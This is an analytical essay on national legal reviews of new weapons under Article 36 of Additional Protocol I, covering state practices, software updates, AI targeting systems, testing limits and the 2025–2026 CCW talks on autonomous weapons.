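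Belgium provides the best example of a test that led to a condition on a weapon's use. Its Royal Military Academy studied non-lethal projectiles by firing them at substitutes for the human body and running computer models of the impact. The commission could use these studies to recommend guidelines for users, including safe firing distances. This is much harder for software that chooses targets, because distance is only one of many conditions that may affect whether the software makes a mistake.

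The nine states also differ on matters that Boulanin had considered central to autonomous weapons. The Netherlands does not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because its procurement staff already examine it. Germany requires a description of the weapon's reliability and of the risks that remain when troops use it as intended. The Dutch approach works well enough for rifles, because a jam mainly endangers the soldier holding the weapon. But a failure of target recognition can kill civilians, and procurement staff who check reliability to protect their own troops may overlook that risk.

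The United States takes a similarly traditional view of targeting. It told SIPRI that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because a lawyer may need the facts of a particular operation to know whether an attack is lawful. Boulanin had argued in 2015 that reviewers must consider those issues in advance when a weapon chooses its own targets. The United States dealt with some of the problem through a separate policy, under which two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they entered service. The policy also required designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". None of the other eight states' entries mentions a special policy on autonomy.

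Most reviewers depend on tests that others run. Sweden's delegation relies on the authority that wants the weapon for test results, but may ask for more if they do not meet scientific criteria. The Dutch never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, but they may accept another government's if that government explains its reasoning or has earned their trust. The Dutch practice is less strict than the ICRC's guidance, in which the ICRC tells buyers to reach their own conclusion.

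Several states have quicker procedures for urgent needs. In Belgium, legal advisers can assess a weapon themselves if the commission cannot meet in time, such as when troops abroad need to borrow another state's ammunition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) lists three points at which a review normally takes place: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying the equipment, and when the equipment enters service. For urgent purchases, its lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up later. A lawyer could probably advise on a new rifle quickly enough for a commander who urgently needs it, but would find it hard to assess complex targeting software as quickly.

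For software, the weakest part of these procedures may be the rules for reopening a review. Most of the nine states review a weapon again after some kind of modification or when circumstances change, but none of their entries mentions software updates. A month earlier, the organisation Article 36 had asked for software updates to trigger a new review. Norway also reviews existing weapons, where appropriate, when it takes on new international obligations, so a treaty on human control could lead it to reconsider weapons already in service.

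The compendium answers part of the organisation's complaint about small teams of lawyers, since Belgium's commission includes a doctor and an adviser on research and technology, and Sweden's delegation has medical, military and arms technology experts. But these descriptions come from the states themselves, and only from states willing to provide them. Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduced no individual reviews that a reader could check them against.

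SIPRI's publications differ on Germany's steering group. The 2015 paper dates the group to 2005 and describes its findings as non-binding, while the compendium dates it to 2015 and describes them as binding unless overruled. A ministry regulation of June 2016 may explain the change in legal effect, but the 2005 date looks like a mistake. The United States told SIPRI that its review records are classified, although the ICRC's guide had reported in 2006 that most were not. Swedes can request unclassified records, and New Zealanders may be able to obtain their country's records under a freedom of information law.

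### How many states conduct reviews

In 2015 Boulanin put the number of states known to have a review mechanism at 12 to 15, equivalent to 7 to 9 per cent of the Protocol's 174 parties. The organisation Article 36 wrote in 2016 that fewer than 30 states had known procedures, but Boulanin was one of its two sources, so its figure is probably a cautious upper limit rather than a sign that the number had grown.

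The states known to conduct reviews are consistent with these figures. Australia and Russia outlined their procedures in Geneva in 2015, and with Israel and the nine states in the compendium they make twelve. If SIPRI counted the two non-parties, Israel and the United States, the proportion of parties known to comply is even lower. A few more states may conduct reviews without disclosing them. The ICRC kept trying to interest other states, and according to The Strategist it invited representatives of 13 countries to a three-day seminar on Article 36 in Australia in late 2018.

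### The limits of prediction

SIPRI returned to Geneva on 10 April 2018 for an event on Article 36 reviews, held during that year's first round of CCW talks on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), a legal adviser to the ICRC urged states to start reviews early and to study where they would use a weapon. Richard Moyes, who runs the organisation Article 36, wanted reviewers to make sure people could control a weapon in several ways. He conceded that this requires accurate information about the weapon's surroundings, objectives and period of operation, which is not always available.

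Martin Hagström, who managed the Swedish armed forces' weapons research programme at the country's defence research agency, regarded "AI" and "autonomy" as meaningless terms for an engineer. He described AI as "a solution to problems we don't know how to solve yet". He preferred to talk about a system's "design space", the conditions its engineers designed it for. He argued that an autonomous system soon becomes unpredictable outside those conditions.

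Hagström thought perfect prediction was impossible and that no state could realistically control for every design space, but he still wanted extensive tests and well-trained operators. His argument is another reason to attach conditions of use to an approval, though someone then has to notice when the surroundings change. If a state approved a weapon for open desert and the fighting moved into a town, the reviewer would be far away. Participants discussed after the talks how reviews could not be conducted on the spot. The weapon's operator or commander would therefore have to decide whether to stop using it, and would need to know where its design space ends.

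## 2018 to 2026: learning systems, targeting software and the treaty talks

A software update can make a weapon's test results out of date, even if the weapon is used only in the environment for which a state approved it. Lawyers disagree about whether every such update needs a new legal review.

### When a changed system needs a new review

The Australian defence department's guide of April 2024, which Buchan quotes, extends the legal review of an autonomous weapon over its whole life, "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". The legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders had taken a similar position in a 2023 article. This approach makes sense for software that learns, because a review describes the version that engineers tested, and after a few rounds of retraining the armed forces may be using something quite different.

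Buchan thinks this goes further than the treaty. Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and in his view an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change, which the state must judge case by case. The British defence ministry set a lower threshold in 2016, writing that "any change" in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review.

An invented example shows where the two approaches differ. A state approves software that recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of buses for tanks. A year later the manufacturer retrains it on new pictures, and the figures rise to 98 per cent and 3 per cent. The risk to people on buses has tripled, but a procurement office might well call the change an improvement, because in a trial with 900 tanks and 100 buses the share of correct answers rises from 95.4 to 97.9 per cent.

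The change is surely material, so Buchan and Australia would both require a new review. But inspecting the update would not reveal the extra errors. Someone has to repeat the trials, separately for tanks and buses, to find out whether there is a material change to review. A commitment to review weapons in service gives a state a reason to run those trials, while a state that waits for a material change may never discover that one has happened.

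Gradual change is harder still. If the error rate for buses starts at 1 per cent and each monthly update adds 0.3 percentage points, no single update looks material, but the rate reaches 4.6 per cent after a year. Testers can catch this by comparing each version with the one the reviewer approved rather than with last month's. Accuracy can also fall while the software stays the same, for example if the enemy starts using different vehicles.

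Buchan has the better reading of the treaty, since the word "new" has to exclude something. But his rule only works if the armed forces keep testing, which is much of what advocates of lifelong review want. A state could repeat the tests after every update and reopen the legal analysis only when the results fall outside limits set in the first review. That would spare small review offices much work.

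According to Buchan, several participants at a University of Queensland expert meeting in March 2023 wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the conditions for which a reviewer had considered a weapon, including the expected threat and the command arrangements. They could then better judge when the weapon needed a further review and when ordinary legal advice about an operation was enough. Buchan accepts that a commander with a legal adviser can in principle carry out a review in the field, but he doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review a weapon that uses AI, or an engineer to ask.

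### Whether targeting software needs a review

A decision-support system may recommend a target without firing a weapon or making the final decision, so a state has to work out whether Article 36 applies to it. According to SIPRI's 2017 report, a surveillance system needs a legal review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process".

Buchan applies this criterion to three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas from 2023, relying on press reports and Human Rights Watch for how they work. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. On Buchan's account, people make the final decision to attack in each case, but he concludes that all three systems are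 still means of warfare because they help operators find enemy forces and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not meet the criterion.

Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so this is a test of the concept and does not show that Israel broke Article 36. The criterion also needs to be narrower, because planners use maps and weather forecasts in targeting too, and reviewing every such source would be impractical. Buchan's exclusion of mapping software makes sense only if the information must bear directly on which person or object the force attacks.

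A state that reviews only weapons and weapon systems, as Buchan says the United States does, could reach a different result. It would have to decide whether the software is an "integral element" of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed as part of the missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. With Gospel, analysts and officers interrupt the chain, so a lawyer could say that Gospel is not part of any weapon and needs no review.

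That result is hard to defend because the same recognition software would need a review if engineers connected it to a missile but not if it displayed its answer on a screen, even where the person at the screen nearly always agrees with it. States that review methods of warfare have another basis for reviewing such software. Buchan cites Klaudia Klonowska, who argued in an article on decision-support systems that they are at least methods of warfare and therefore need a review.

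The experts negotiating in Geneva may have accidentally widened the category of weapon system. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The report the group adopted in September 2026 instead refers to weapons and components "operating together". The group's chair said the meaning was much the same, but the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors and analytical software, the parts that find a target may change from one attack to the next, and on a literal reading anything capable of contributing could belong to the weapon. Sari thinks Article 36 might then cover equipment that is not itself a weapon or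 means of warfare, and that it is unclear whether states intended this. Lavender and Gospel would probably still fall outside the description, which covers only systems that can attack without intervention by a human operator.

A state that accepts it must review targeting software still needs the review to produce something useful. Where's Daddy? is a good test case, because following people home creates an obvious danger to their families and neighbours. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders of that danger, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. The rules on proportionality and precautions already require most of this. A review would add more if it set a specific limit, such as banning attacks on low-ranking fighters at home or requiring a recent count of the people in the building before any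 attack.

Such software can also raise questions outside the law of armed conflict. Mass surveillance may interfere with civilians' right to privacy, and Buchan suggests that the reviewer tell commanders to consider limiting its scope and duration. He adds that if a government develops surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins when the government sees a military use for it.

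### What test results can show

Suppose a reviewer receives excellent test results for an AI-enabled weapon. Buchan gives several reasons why these may not be enough to approve it.

Modern AI mostly relies on neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and developers cannot always explain why a network gives a particular answer. Buchan worries that a weapon might correctly distinguish combatants from civilians in repeated tests and that its success might still be "more luck than judgement". For instance, if most of the soldiers in the training pictures stood among trees, the program may have learned to look for trees. It would do well on similar pictures but mistake a farmer in an orchard for a soldier. People cannot fully explain how they recognise a soldier either, but armies have centuries of experience of the mistakes people make.

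The training data may also be incomplete, artificial or biased, a problem that Laura Bruun and Marta Bo examined for SIPRI in 2025. A system trained on such data may behave unpredictably in new surroundings. Engineers can fill a gap by collecting more data, but only if they suspect it exists. Test cases taken from the same collection as the training data will have the same gap.

A system that keeps learning after approval is a worse problem because it can develop untested behaviour. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) write that armed forces "almost certainly" cannot carry out the testing they need before fielding a weapon that learns in real time. They want to exclude such learning from the basic definition of autonomy, since including it would settle the debate about these weapons in advance. The obvious remedy is to let the software learn during development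 and then freeze it. The GGE on LAWS draft pointed towards this approach in its provision that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. Each later round of retraining then produces a new version for the armed forces to test.

Enemies can also deceive a weapon's sensors. In Buchan's example, someone alters a school bus's appearance so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Ordinary trials don't measure this danger well. A weapon that is right in 99 per cent of trials fails about once in a hundred similar cases, but an enemy who discovers one of those failures can cause it repeatedly. Testers can try to fool the system themselves, but they will find only some of the ways to do it.

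Testing is still useful for a frozen system in familiar conditions. Trials can put a lower limit on its success rate, and statistical methods of the kind Zhao and colleagues described in 2025 can check a simulator against the real world. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, accepted in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva experts, that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, but maintained that more complex systems "could not reliably be tested in this way".

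Governments disagreed about how much testing to ask for. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of a September session, Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Australia and Ukraine supported "realistic" simulations. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only when necessary, because other evidence may be enough. Australia and Singapore wanted weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, which seems sensible, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but neither term sets a numerical threshold for reviewers. The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

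Under Buchan's approach, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Few neural networks would meet the explainability requirement, so in practice strict conditions of use would become the normal outcome for AI-enabled weapons. Human control is the least certain of the three limits because of automation bias.

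### Conditions of use for an armed vehicle

Buchan would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist of conditions for the uncrewed vehicle that is accurate only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather.

Speed, ground and weather can each be good or bad, which makes eight combinations, and the tests in the example cover only the best and the worst. The results therefore don't show which conditions cause the errors. Rain may cause them all while speed hardly matters, or the vehicle may cope with any one difficulty but not with two. The reviewer can order more tests or approve only the combination known to be good. Showing 99 per cent reliability takes 299 faultless trials for each combination, or 2,392 for all eight. Many states would therefore prefer the narrow approval.

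The checklist must also define "low speed" and "good weather", preferably in the units the testers used (kilometres per hour, metres of visibility, degrees of tilt). Engineers can build some limits into the machine. For example, a lock could stop the gun from firing above the approved speed, so nobody has to remember the rule under fire. Weather is harder to handle because it can change after the vehicle has set off, so the commander needs a way to stop the attack.

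Even within these limits, a good score at telling combatants from civilians does not answer every legal question. The vehicle may recognise a soldier but fail to detect that he is surrendering. It may find a lawful target beside a crowded shelter, where the commander has to consider proportionality. The reviewer would need separate evidence on both points or would have to restrict the vehicle to places where neither situation is likely to arise.

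SIPRI's own work moved towards such limits. In 2015 Boulanin had suggested that a reviewer might attach conditions restricting time, place and type of target. In 2020 he and colleagues at SIPRI and the ICRC made such restrictions the main subject of *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They grouped them into controls on how the weapon operates, controls on its surroundings (such as keeping civilians out of the area) and controls through human supervision. For Buchan's vehicle, these might be a speed lock, a fenced perimeter and an operator who can stop it.

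Another SIPRI report in 2025 set out options for multilateral policy. The change of emphasis is understandable because even if a national reviewer places strong limits on a weapon, the next state to buy it may choose weaker ones.

### What the treaty talks ask of reviewers

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on a weapon's targets, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. It also said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in wording taken almost entirely from Article 36, and encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily.

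The draft went beyond the text of Article 36 by saying that states should ensure a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Retraining that triples the errors on buses would presumably qualify. Buchan takes a similar position but uses the word "material", which the United Kingdom proposed at the September session because reviewers are more used to it. Mozambique agreed that it would be clearer. In March, Stop Killer Robots had asked the experts to delete "significant" because it feared that states would read the word too permissively.

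According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine defended the separate provision on modifications and called legal reviews an emerging standard of international law. It noted that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective reviews, while some parties to it have none. The United Kingdom found the text particularly valuable on the voluntary exchange of practices. Boulanin had seen similar value in such exchanges in 2015.

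Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, was more guarded. In another United Nations transcript, from the last day of the session, it listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use the word "must". It insisted that the experts' work should not become a step towards a treaty, and that each state would conduct reviews only according to its existing obligations, so it understood the stronger verb to create no new duty.

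The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Treaty supporters were disappointed by parts of it but wanted to use it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had said the same of the draft and asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A reviewer could apply the ban without deciding how much human control is enough.

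Russia saw no need for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it argued that existing law fully applies and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, but still wanted to base negotiations on the report. Neither side had much reason to oppose legal reviews, because those who think existing law is enough can cite reviews as the way to apply it, and Stop Killer Robots wanted to turn the text on reviews and testing into binding rules.

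The CCW's review conference in November had to choose between these positions, and any state could block a decision. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on new rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

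In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At around two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The states will work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

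The conference therefore gave reviewers no new rule to apply, and they still have no binding standard for how much human control an attack requires. The organisation Article 36 had complained about this in 2016. In Buchan's view, a change in a state's legal obligations requires a new review even when the weapon has not changed. If states agree on binding rules by 2028, those that accept them would then have to reconsider weapons they have already approved.
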